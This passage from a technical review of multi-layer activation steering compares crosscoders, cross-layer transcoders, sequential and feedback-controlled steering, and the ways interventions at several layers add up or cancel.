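Lindsey and colleagues then found that most features had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones in earlier and later layers. The length sometimes dropped suddenly but more often gradually, and many features kept a substantial length across most or all of the model. When they restricted each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, performance improved steadily as the window widened, and the gains didn't drop off beyond any particular width. So there seems to be no typical number of layers that a feature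 spans.

A feature's gradual rise across layers is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but it may also occur because one layer produces the feature and the next only amplifies it. Decoder lengths may also overstate how many layers a feature spans. *fmxcoders* reports that, on average, only one or two layers effectively drive a standard crosscoder feature's activation.

The results on direction were mixed in the same way as the measurements in the previous section. Most features' decoder vectors were much more similar between layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. The amount of drift varied a lot between features. One kept a fairly stable direction wherever it was strong, another turned at about the same rate as it faded, and a third persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.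 Lindsey and colleagues plotted these patterns but gave no average cosine, so the drift can't be compared directly with Henry's figure of 0.285. They called the whole study preliminary.

A smaller experiment suggests that the drift comes from the MLPs. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the stream entering an MLP and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only in the input, only in the output, and in both. For features in both, the input and output directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied widely. The MLP apparently writes many features along a different direction without changing their meaning. In the equation d_{l+1} = d_l + g_l, the local effect g_l can therefore point in a different direction from d_l even when both belong to the same feature.

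For steering, this means that a feature can keep the same meaning across layers while its direction changes. The third example is the hardest case for a shared direction, because the feature is present at every layer and the crosscoder has a usable vector for each layer, but none of those vectors would work at all of them.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder describes what the residual stream contains at each layer. A transcoder describes how an MLP changes it, by predicting the MLP's output from its input through sparse features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this across layers in order to trace how language models reach their answers. A CLT feature belongs to one layer, l, and reads the residual stream there:

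a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc^l h_l)

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Here h_l is the stream as the MLP at layer l receives it, after attention. The CLT then reconstructs the MLP output at layer m from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_m = Σ_{l ≤ m} W_dec^{l→m} a_l

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the equation for an ordinary, per-layer transcoder, which keeps only the term with l = m. All the other terms are cross-layer, so a feature that the CLT detects at layer 3 can supply part of the MLP output at layer 9.

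A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature has one activation but a different vector for each layer it writes to. A shared direction uses the same vector at every layer, while independent directions can be unrelated and apply under unrelated conditions. A CLT feature's vectors can also point in unrelated directions, but they all apply under the same conditions because they share an activation. The feature also fixes the vectors' relative lengths, so a person steering with it needs one overall strength instead of one for each layer.

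This arrangement uses no fewer parameters than separate directions, since a feature at the first layer has as many decoder parameters as a set of jointly trained steering vectors, one for every layer. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that fewer parameters might be needed if one learned a single linear map from each layer to the next, shared by all features, and used it to carry each feature's vector forward. They think this might keep most of the benefit, but report no test. If it worked, most drift would be a predictable change of coordinates, and one direction could serve many layers once it was suitably transformed for each.

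The number of layers a feature spans means something different in a CLT than in a crosscoder trained on the residual stream. A crosscoder's vector for layer 15 approximates the feature's accumulated effect at that layer, while a CLT's vector captures only what that layer's MLP adds for the feature. If a feature simply persists in the stream after it first appears, later MLPs add nothing for it. An accurate CLT could then give it a single decoder vector, at the layer where it starts, but a crosscoder would still need one at every layer where it persists.

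### Steering with one feature at many layers

To steer with a CLT feature, Ameisen and colleagues change its activation and then change what it writes. If the feature has activation a and they multiply it by M, the change to the MLP output at layer m is

(M − 1) a w_m

where w_m is the feature's decoder vector for that layer. Setting M to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and a larger M strengthens it. For most of their tests they used M = −1, which reverses the contribution. In one of these, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and reversed features that represented the final digit 6. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95, the answer one would get by adding 9 to 9 in the last place. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, however, where the same logic predicts 92.

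Ameisen and colleagues warn that steering by adding w_m at each layer as the model runs risks counting the feature's effect twice. Suppose the feature's vectors are (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0, 1) at layer 11. If the real MLP at layer 11 writes (0, 1) because it detects what layer 10 wrote, adding (1, 0) at layer 10 is enough to produce both. Adding (0, 1) at layer 11 as well gives (1, 2), which is longer than the intended (1, 1) and points in a slightly different direction.

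Ameisen and colleagues solve this with constrained patching. They pick a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range at their original values, apart from the planned changes, then resume the forward pass from the end of the range. No MLP within the range can respond to the intervention, so each part is added only once. In the example, the change to the stream is (1, 1). They also keep the attention patterns from the original pass, so their tests leave out any effect steering would have by changing which tokens the model attends to.

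The range matters because it blocks real responses as well as duplicates. One prompt had the model complete the acronym "DAG" for a fictional "Digital Analytics Group". The features for "Analytics" acted mostly through features at layer 13 and later that promoted parts of the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range extended further and blocked the later features from responding. In their main tests, they chose the end layer that gave the largest effect for each group of features, so the reported effects are best cases.

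Ordinary addition at every layer can double count a feature, depending on why the feature spans layers. If layers 10 and 11 work in parallel from the same earlier input, layer 11 does not respond to what layer 10 adds, and adding both vectors gives the correct result, (1, 1). If layer 11 amplifies what layer 10 wrote, adding both vectors overshoots. The decoder vectors look identical in the two cases, so telling them apart requires intervening on the model.

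### Do features that span layers work better?

Features that span layers seem to work better than per-layer features for tracing computations. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT). They tested it on prompts where the original model predicted the correct next token with less than 80% confidence, and the replacement made the same prediction on 50% of them. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features matched it less often. CLTs need more decoder parameters, but with equal training compute they were better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and comparable on others.

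Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also gave shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders. For an analogy about which country goes with Copenhagen, the per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. The average path from input to output in that example was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

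The advantage of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) nearly disappears in vision models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) compared them with per-layer transcoders on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image encoder uses one token for each patch of a picture, plus a summary token for the whole picture. When they replaced all 12 MLPs for the summary token only, accuracy hardly changed with either method, and CLTs were ahead by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points on three datasets. When they replaced the MLPs for every token, CLTs fell behind by 0.4 to 2.8 points. On ImageNet-100, accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 68.9% with CLTs and to 70.1% with per-layer transcoders.

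Judging by the CLTs' weights, the likely reason is that the features at each layer accounted for most of that layer's MLP output for patch tokens, so the cross-layer connections had little to add. The summary token, by contrast, drew on features from many earlier layers. Whether spanning layers is useful may therefore depend on the token as well as the feature. If language models behave similarly, a steering vector added at every token position could have good cross-layer structure at some positions and very little at others.

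CLTs trained on language models use their cross-layer connections much more. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured this in two openly available CLTs, one for Llama 3.2 1B and one for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they calculated what share of the total squared length of its decoder vectors belonged to layers after the one where the feature reads. The share was generally above 80% for features that did not resemble any single neuron. In late layers, a distinct group of features that closely matched a neuron had a share of around 50%.

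The 80% is partly due to the number of later layers a feature can write to. A feature at the first of Llama's 16 layers would have 94% of its squared length in later layers if it wrote equally to all 16. At layer 12, counting from zero, an equal spread would give 75%, so a share above 80% there means that the feature writes more strongly, on average, to later layers than to its own. Someone who used only the vector for the feature's own layer would miss most of what the CLT learned about the feature.

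The most direct test of steering is in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (November 2026). Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin trained several kinds of feature on eight small language models and used them to steer sentiment and truthfulness at all layers. To compare the methods fairly, they set each one's strength so that steering changed the output probabilities by the same amount overall.

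The paper's own method, sparse-to-sparse, gives each layer its own features and directions but trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's. Training starts at the output and works backward. The table shows how far steering GPT-2 Medium with each method moved a classifier's probability of positive sentiment, averaged over steering up and down.

| Features used for steering | Shift in probability |
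|---|---|
| Shared encoder, separate decoders | 0.127 |
| Separate SAEs | 0.139 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.148 |
| CLT | 0.160 |
| Crosscoder | 0.167 |
| SAEs trained to preserve the model's output | 0.171 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.186 |

The methods ranked in the same order for truthfulness in this model. Across all eight models and both tasks, CLTs and crosscoders always beat separate SAEs and per-layer transcoders, and sparse-to-sparse came first in 15 of 16 cases. Linking the layers therefore appears to help steering.

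Training features to preserve the model's output also helps. SAEs trained this way beat CLTs and crosscoders in most settings, even though they have no cross-layer features. Kaneko and colleagues also trained their sparse-to-sparse features with an output-based objective at the last layer, so the method's lead probably doesn't come only from linking features across layers.

The poor result for the shared encoder shows that using the same vectors to detect features at every layer works badly. The method still had a separate decoder for each layer, and the decoders supply the directions that steering adds, so the experiment doesn't test adding the same vector at every layer.

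### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are useful for steering only if their features correspond to something the model does. Lange and colleagues argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) that these features sometimes do not. Suppose that in the model, features A cause features B at a middle layer, and B cause features C at a later layer. A CLT can produce C directly from A and skip B. Its output is still correct, but its explanation omits a step that the model needs.

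They showed this with a model they understood because they had set its weights by hand. It takes four inputs and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. In a longer LessWrong post of the same title, Lange and colleagues report that the CLT they trained on this model reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature at the second. Its eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table from inputs to final answers. A per-layer transcoder, which can't write to later layers, recovered the real second step.

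The training objective explains why a CLT would do this. In Ameisen and colleagues' CLT, the penalty on active features also depends on the length of their decoder vectors, but it uses the length of all a feature's vectors concatenated. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of √4 = 2, while four separate features, one for each layer, have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes to later layers than when new features activate there. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder adds up the lengths separately, so using one feature across several layers does not reduce the penalty in this way.

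Lange and colleagues propose the same separate penalty as the most promising fix for CLTs. A commenter on the post tried it on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how unevenly active features were spread over the layers. If that informal result holds up, the penalty discount isn't the main cause of the unevenness. Another proposal is to let features write only to roughly the next five layers. This would prevent the longest jumps and make training take less compute, but Lange and colleagues had not tested it.

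In real models the evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true steps of the computation. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) often had more than three times as many active features at layer 0 as at later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, Lange and colleagues traced what contributed to the model's top prediction on 60 prompts. Nearly all of the contribution came from features in layers 0 and 1 when they used the CLT, but it built up roughly evenly over the layers when they used per-layer transcoders.

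They then examined one phrase from the MIT software license, which Gemma completes with "sell". Per-layer transcoders found late features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead, with a similar effect on an invented license that the model could not have memorized. The CLT had no matching features. Its explanation linked the license's words almost directly to the answer, as if the model had only memorized the text.

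Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a CLT feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the original computation. But cross-layer superposition could also explain the pattern. If several layers build a feature together from many neurons, no single neuron at one layer should match it.

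One commenter on the post pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy model's function, and asked whether the missing step mattered if the answers were right. Lange and colleagues replied that a CLT is supposed to reveal how the model solved the task. Another commenter cared about unfaithfulness only where it led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than the 16 it was trained on. The second commenter's standard seems the right one for steering, because a steering vector is meant to work beyond the examples that produced it.

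Per-layer transcoders can also diverge from the model's real mechanism, as a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows with a toy model that computes absolute values. Lange and colleagues concede that in the license example the CLT could be right and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The steering result makes this less likely, because the verb features changed the output as expected on two different texts.

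Interventions on the original model provide the best evidence for CLTs, but only partial support. Ameisen and colleagues compared the CLT's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another with the effects of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes to the original model and to its CLT-based replacement for a given prompt, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors compounded over the following layers. Anthropic's researchers had noted the underlying problem in the Copenhagen example, where per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other and the CLT hid this interaction completely.

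*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) later used CLTs to find which features contribute to the next token and which contribute to an internal concept such as toxicity, as measured by a linear classifier on the stream. In Gemma 2 2B, removing features that mattered only for toxicity cut the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing features that mattered only for the next token changed that token every time and left the toxicity score at 101.8. Results for truthfulness were weaker, and in Llama 3.2 1B removing the truthfulness features had almost no effect on the score. The results show that CLT features can have the effects the method predicts, but a feature that skips a step could pass the same test because it would also affect the outcome.

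Skipped steps are a greater problem for steering at many layers than for steering at one. When only a feature's first vector is added, the model's later layers compute its effects. Adding the later vectors too inserts effects that the CLT learned from its training text, even if the model would not have computed them in the new context. For example, a license feature might directly promote the word "sell" at a late layer, even in a sentence where the model's verb features would have favored "selling".

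## How do interventions at several layers add up?

When someone steers several layers, each later vector is added to a residual stream that the earlier ones have already changed. If the added vectors are small, their combined effect is roughly the sum of their separate effects. The effects of removing directions combine differently.

### The rule for small additions

Suppose someone adds a vector s_l to h_l just before layer l. The skip connection copies this change forward, and the layer's own output also responds to it. For a small change, one matrix describes both:

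A_l = I + ∂f_l/∂h_l

The identity matrix I represents the copy. The second term gives how much each coordinate of the layer's output changes for a small change in each coordinate of its input. A_l is the layer's Jacobian, and *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computed it exactly for every layer of real models. That calculation used one token at a time, so it leaves out what attention carries between tokens.

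If earlier additions have already shifted the stream by δ_l when it reaches layer l, then

δ_{l+1} ≈ A_l (δ_l + s_l)

Repeating this step up to the last layer, L, gives the total shift at the end of the model:

δ_final ≈ Σ_l J_l s_l, where J_l = A_L … A_{l+1} A_l

J_l describes how the remaining layers transform a change made at layer l. If every J_l is close to the identity, adding αu at n layers shifts the final stream by about nαu, the same as adding nαu once. But small departures from the identity compound across layers. Adding αu at each of the last ten layers shifts the final stream by 5.9αu if every layer passes on 90% of the change along u, and by 17.5αu if every layer amplifies it by 10%.

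The formula also gives the best direction for each layer. Let w be a direction at the end of the model that produces the behaviour, so that w·h_final measures how strongly the model shows it. The change in this score is

Σ_l (J_lᵀ w)·s_l

The most effective vector of a fixed length to add at layer l points along J_lᵀ w. *J-CoT* (2026) uses this kind of calculation, with a Jacobian averaged over many inputs, to find the direction at an intermediate layer that corresponds to a given direction at the output. If J_lᵀ w points the same way at every layer, a shared direction can work as well as separate ones. Otherwise, separate directions can have a larger effect for the same total length, though they may not generalize better.

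The next layer leaves some directions nearly unchanged but cancels or enlarges others. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous one wrote, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, they tested small changes along the directions that made up the largest parts of a layer's output. Where the next layer was correcting the previous one, it tended either to cancel such a change completely or to enlarge it by about half. Elsewhere, most of these directions passed through unchanged. The next layer may therefore erase a steering vector that lies along directions the model has just written, though not every steering vector does.

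*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared the final-layer shifts caused by vectors trained at different layers to improve reasoning. The vectors improved performance by similar amounts, but the shift from steering at the last layer had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the others. Steering at an earlier layer therefore does not simply reproduce the shift that comes from steering at the last layer.

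The rule also ignores curvature. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the neglected terms grow with the square of the push, so doubling a push roughly quadruples the error. Kunda and colleagues use the same approximation to turn fine-tuned weights into steering vectors. The approximation holds only if the second derivatives are small enough.

### Counting the same signal several times

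The usual way to steer many layers is to add each layer's own difference-in-means vector, d_l. This counts part of the signal more than once, because d_l already contains everything the earlier layers contributed.

Suppose three layers have d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (1, 1) and d_3 = (1, 2), and later layers carry additions forward unchanged. The target is the difference present at the third layer, (1, 2). Adding all three vectors gives (3, 3), which is 1.9 times too long. It also points in the wrong direction, because it counts what the first layer adds to the difference three times, what the second adds twice and what the third adds once. Lowering the strength changes only the length, so dividing it by three gives (1, 1), which still points in the wrong direction.

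The local effects, or local steps, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), which sum to the correct total, (1, 2). If the direction never changed, the accumulated vectors would all be equal, and adding them would only make the intervention stronger, which a lower strength setting can fix. So double counting distorts the direction only to the extent that features change direction between layers.

In real models, the difference in activations often stops growing partway through the layers. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how prompting for a persona trait changes activations, separating what each layer adds from what has accumulated up to that layer. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer earlier researchers had chosen for single-layer steering was the last one with a large local effect or the one right after it. The accumulated effect began to level off around the same depth.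 Adding the accumulated vector once at that layer inserts nearly the whole difference, and adding it again at later layers mostly repeats it.

Local steps can still double count, as cross-layer transcoder features can, if adding the first step already causes later layers to write theirs. In this example, adding those later steps as well would give (1, 4). The right amount to add can't be determined from an unsteered model's vectors, because it depends on how the model responds.

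### Refitting each layer after the earlier changes

Sequential estimation measures that response. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) used it for Mean-AcT, which shifts activations by the difference between the averages for two sets of examples. The source examples show the behaviour to be changed, such as toxic text, and the target examples show the desired behaviour. According to *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, one computes the difference at the first layer, adds it to the source activations and runs them through that layer. One then measures the difference that remains at the second layer, adds that, and repeats this at each later layer, leaving the target examples unsteered throughout.

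In the example above, the first layer's vector is (1, 0). If the model does not respond to it, the remaining difference is (0, 1) at the second layer and, after that is added, (0, 1) again at the third, so the method recovers the local steps. If the model produces the later steps itself, nothing remains to be added, and the total is (1, 2) in both cases.

Rodríguez and colleagues report that this controlled behaviour better than estimating all the layers at once. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* compared the two methods on 1,000 prompts that tend to make a model produce toxic text. The table gives the percentage of outputs rated toxic by a trained classifier and by a language model.

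| Method | Gemma 2 2B, classifier | Gemma 2 2B, judge | Llama 3 8B, classifier | Llama 3 8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 13.42 | 5.80 | 15.00 |
| Mean-AcT, all layers at once | 1.12 | 5.20 | 1.78 | 6.56 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68 | 3.23 | 1.21 | 5.09 |
| With feedback control | 0.51 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 4.36 |

Sequential estimation reduced toxicity further in both models but made them slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Perplexity on that text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 14.53 to 14.92 for Gemma and from 9.36 to 9.83 for Llama.

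The last row adds ideas from control engineering. Let e_k be the difference that remains at layer k and u_k the vector added there. The remaining difference then develops as

e_{k+1} = A_k (e_k − u_k) + w_k

Here A_k is an average Jacobian, and w_k is a disturbance that covers what the averages miss, such as variation between prompts. Ordinary steering makes u_k proportional to the current error, so a persistent disturbance leaves a persistent error. For example, in one dimension, with A = 1, w = 1 and u equal to half the error, the error settles at 2.

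The controller in PID steering adds two terms. The first is proportional to the sum of past errors and keeps growing until it cancels the disturbance, which brings the error to zero in the one-dimensional example. The second responds to how fast the error is changing, which reduces overshoot. PID steering had the lowest toxicity in the table, but its lead over sequential Mean-AcT is about as large as the variation between runs. Summing past errors makes the most sense with sequential estimates, because with vectors from an unsteered model it would add up accumulated effects that already overlap.

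Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, found no such advantage from refitting. They steered six personality traits in five models, at two or three layers chosen by five different rules. Recomputing the vectors after each addition gave a better average than computing them all at once in only 18 of the 50 comparisons. This is probably because they recomputed the vectors by running both sets of examples through the steered model. Adding the same vector to both sets leaves the difference between them almost unchanged, so recomputing does not remove the part already added. They also chose the layers again at each round, which makes the effect of refitting harder to isolate.

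### Removing a direction more than once

Directional ablation subtracts (h·u)u from an activation h, which sets its component along the unit vector u to zero. Repeating the ablation on the same activation changes nothing, whereas repeated additions accumulate. Ablating again at later layers is still useful because those layers can add the component back, and ablating after every layer removes whatever they add along u.

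A shared direction may miss part of the signal if the feature drifts. Suppose the signal at a later layer lies along v, which has cosine c with the removed direction u. For a signal of size s, ablation leaves

s(v − cu)

Ablating u leaves a signal of s(1 − c²) for a layer that reads along v, since v·v = 1 and u·v = c. With a cosine of 0.9, 19% of the signal stays readable, and with a cosine of 0.5, 75% does. Henry's average cosine of 0.285 between a concept's starting and final directions would leave 92%. This calculation covers only signal already present along v. Ablating u early may also stop later layers from producing the signal.

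A separate direction for each layer can match the drift across layers, but it can also remove more from the stream than one shared direction. Ablating n perpendicular directions at n layers removes n dimensions, apart from anything the layers in between write back. Overlapping directions remove less. If two directions have cosine c, ablating one and then the other deletes one dimension and shrinks a second to a fraction c of its size, which is 90% at a cosine of 0.9 and half at 0.5.

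The second ablation can also restore some of what the first removed. If h = (3, 4), u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), ablating u from h gives (0, 4). Ablating v from that gives (−1.92, 1.44), which has a component of −1.92 along u. Removing both directions completely requires projecting out the plane they span in a single step.

Ablating even one direction after every block can do general damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) altered models to produce impaired language, then tried to undo the impairment with this kind of ablation. Removing the direction linked to the impairment worked, but removing random directions also undid most of the impairments, and removal damaged the language of intact models too. A behaviour that disappears after such an ablation therefore need not depend on the removed direction. The obvious check is to remove random directions at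 the same layers and compare the results.

### What makes the simple sum fail

The residual stream's length grows with depth, so no single steering strength suits every layer. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the language a model writes in, a strength of 1 was enough at early layers, while a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. Strong pushes badly damaged coherence at early layers but not at late ones. Scaling the push with the stream's length doesn't always solve this. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), that length rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model. The same strength settings therefore produced a push about 2.5 times as large, and the outputs became incoherent.

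Normalization also makes large pushes saturate, because attention and the MLP read a rescaled copy of the stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the push is perpendicular to it. After rescaling to length 1, a push of 10 gives a component of 0.71 along the steering direction. A push of 100 raises that component to 0.995, but reduces the component that carries the rest of the information about the prompt from 0.71 to 0.10. Similarly, once pushes along the same direction have built up over several layers, adding it at more layers barely raises the steering component and shrinks the rest.

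Later layers can also compensate for an intervention, which researchers call self-repair. They first noticed it when deleting a component had less effect than expected because other components made up for the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later layers already oppose a component's signal before anything is deleted. They tested four models that judged statements true or false, gradually weakening and then reversing the signal from one or two neurons that carried over half of the effect on the answer. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it.

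If compensation is proportional to the push, pushes at different layers still add, because J_l already includes the compensation, which shrinks every push by a fixed percentage. The response was close to linear within the range of the model's natural activations and flattened beyond it. Ahmad and colleagues also tested renormalization, which earlier work had credited with part of self-repair, and found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response.

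Patrawala and colleagues found a similar pattern between neighbouring layers. As they scaled a layer's output up to twice its normal size, the next layer opposed it more, almost linearly, but beyond that the opposition began to weaken. An intervention that is mostly cancelled at low strength could therefore suddenly take effect at a higher one. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) hypothesises that the depth of an intervention also matters, because earlier interventions leave the model more layers in which to correct them.

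Finally, pushes can take activations outside the range the later layers were trained on. Rodríguez and colleagues warn about this for constant shifts, which move every activation by the same amount, even those already close to the target. Their alternative, Linear-AcT, also rescales each coordinate, so the size of the shift depends on the activation. When they use it to suppress a behaviour, they apply it only to values within the range of the source examples.

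The effect of steering depends strongly on its strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied a simplified model in which each context has a freely learned vector and a single matrix turns that vector into predictions. They proved that as the strength increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls. Words unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths, so there is a range in which steering favours the concept before the output collapses onto a few words. They found the predicted patterns in eleven language models. Steering three layers at strength 2 can therefore easily overshoot, even if 2 is the best strength for each layer on its own.

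### How many layers to steer

Nelwan and Wicaksono's *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (August 2026) is the most thorough test of combinations. They steered six personality traits in two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, and measured how much the probability of the yes-or-no answer that fits the trait rose. For each question, they steered each of the 32 layers alone and picked the three with the largest effects. They compared this set with the best of all 4,960 possible sets of three layers.

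The simple ranking came within about 2.6 percentage points of the exhaustive search in every setting, and within one point in most. On questions where the model was not already almost certain of the right answer, the ranking achieved 93–100% of the best possible gain in Llama and 68–98% in Aya. Both methods used the correct answers to choose layers, so the results show what a choice of layers could achieve rather than what a user could get in practice.

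The ranking worked because the layers hardly interacted. The extra effect of steering two layers together, beyond the sum of their separate effects, was about a hundredth of the individual effects. This fits the first-order rule, at least for pairs of layers at this strength. The most effective layers were in the middle of the model, and their steering vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. Nelwan and Wicaksono conclude that these directions can substitute for one another. This suggests that a shared direction might work, though each layer in the study used its own vector.

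Steering more layers eventually did harm. One experiment steered the same layers for every question, using those with the largest average effects. Steering one layer turned 12 correct answers wrong over 2,400 tests, and steering five turned 249 wrong. In Llama, steering four layers at full strength lowered the probability of the intended answer by an average of 4 points and raised perplexity by 143. Dividing the strength by the square root of the number of layers raised the probability by 10 points and perplexity by only 3. So most of the damage came from the total steering strength rather than the number of layers.

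Dividing by the square root keeps the total push constant only if the vectors are perpendicular. For n vectors of equal length with an average cosine of c, the sum is

√(n + n(n − 1)c)

times as long as one vector, assuming the layers pass each addition on unchanged. With four layers and a cosine of 0.65, this is 3.4. Halving the strength still leaves a push 1.7 times as long as at one layer.

Other comparisons have mixed results, and few of them hold the dose constant:

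| Comparison | Result | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbouring layers or one | Four steer more strongly | Each layer gets a unit vector times the strength |
| One, two or three layers, in *TopoSteer* | Three often no better than two | 1 at every layer |
| All layers or one, for generating training data | About equal | Tuned for each |
| Linear-AcT at all layers or at layer 20 | All layers better in Gemma 2 2B | Best of 11 values for each |

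The first row comes from *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. Steering four layers at the same strength setting adds four times as much in total as steering one, so the stronger effect is unsurprising. In *TopoSteer*, under one rule for choosing layers, the average probability of the intended answer in a small Llama model was 73.8% with one layer, 81.4% with two and 75.1% with three. Every layer was steered at a strength of 1, so adding the third may simply have made the total too strong.

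*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), the source of the third row, used steered text to train a classifier that detects unfaithful answers. The best classifier scored 0.692 with steering at one layer and 0.697 with steering at all of them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so spreading the steering out brought almost no benefit. The best strength was 9.0 at one layer and 0.7 per layer at all of them, about a thirteenth as much, which fits the idea that additions accumulate. The Linear-AcT comparison, from *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), is better evidence for using many layers because both versions could use their best strength.

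*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* also found, in preliminary tests on a speech model, that dividing the steering push between layers 0, 8 and 24 worked better than concentrating it. *PIVOT* (2026) trained vectors to steer an AI tutor's teaching moves, and steering at every other layer from 6 to 28 beat steering at layer 20 alone for every move. The multi-layer version also had more trainable parameters, so spreading out the push may not be the only reason it did better.

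Whether steering additional layers helps can depend on the choice of vectors. *Where to Steer* found that on multiple-choice questions, steering two layers worked best with difference-in-means vectors, but steering a single layer worked best with vectors from another method. *CircuitSteer* (2026) chose directions from sparse autoencoder features so that they lined up across layers, and steering improved as it used more layers. Plain difference-in-means vectors at the same layers brought no gain over one layer and made the text much less fluent. This suggests that directions at different layers need to be compatible. A shared direction is the simplest way to ensure this, but the experiment did not include one.

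### Comparing at equal strength

Two methods that intervene at the same number of layers with the same strength setting can still give different total doses. Suppose one method adds the same unit vector at ten layers, and another adds ten different unit vectors with an average pairwise cosine of 0.3. If the layers pass additions on unchanged, the shared vector adds up to a total of length 10 and the separate vectors to one of length 6.1. The shared direction then has 1.6 times the dose at the same strength. It might look better because its dose is closer to ideal, or worse because its dose is too high.

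One way to standardize steering strength is to set it as a fraction of the stream's length. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers passages of fiction between calm and storm, tested eight fractions from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers and rejected settings that made the text too incoherent. Another way is to match the size of changes that occur naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) scales the steering vector to match the size of the difference between the model's activations on a correct prompt and a shuffled one. These methods make a single push easier to interpret, but they don't account for how pushes at several layers combine.

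Matching the outcome, as Kaneko and colleagues did with output probabilities, avoids that problem. Subbiah and colleagues instead maximized how strongly a trait appeared while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. They tried whole-number strengths first and then steps of 0.1 around the best one. A comparison between shared and separate directions could use the same rule, trying the same number of strengths for each version and choosing the best on examples not used in the final test. Reporting results over the whole range of strengths would also show whether one version works better at every strength or only at a particular one.

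## What do per-layer vectors learn when they are trained together?

Joint training fits the vectors for all layers using a single loss. Each training step runs the model with every vector added, measures how far the result is from the target, and adjusts all the vectors slightly to reduce the error. If an early vector already causes most of the desired change, little error remains for the later ones to correct. Sequential estimation also accounts for the vectors added at earlier layers, but it doesn't adjust them again after fitting later ones.

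For a loss on the model's output, and for a single token, the gradient for the vector at layer l is

J_lᵀ g

As before, J_l describes how the remaining layers transform a change made at layer l. The vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final stream. Both depend on the steered model, so a change to one vector can change the gradients for all the others. (If every layer had to use the same vector, its gradient would be the sum of these gradients over the layers.)

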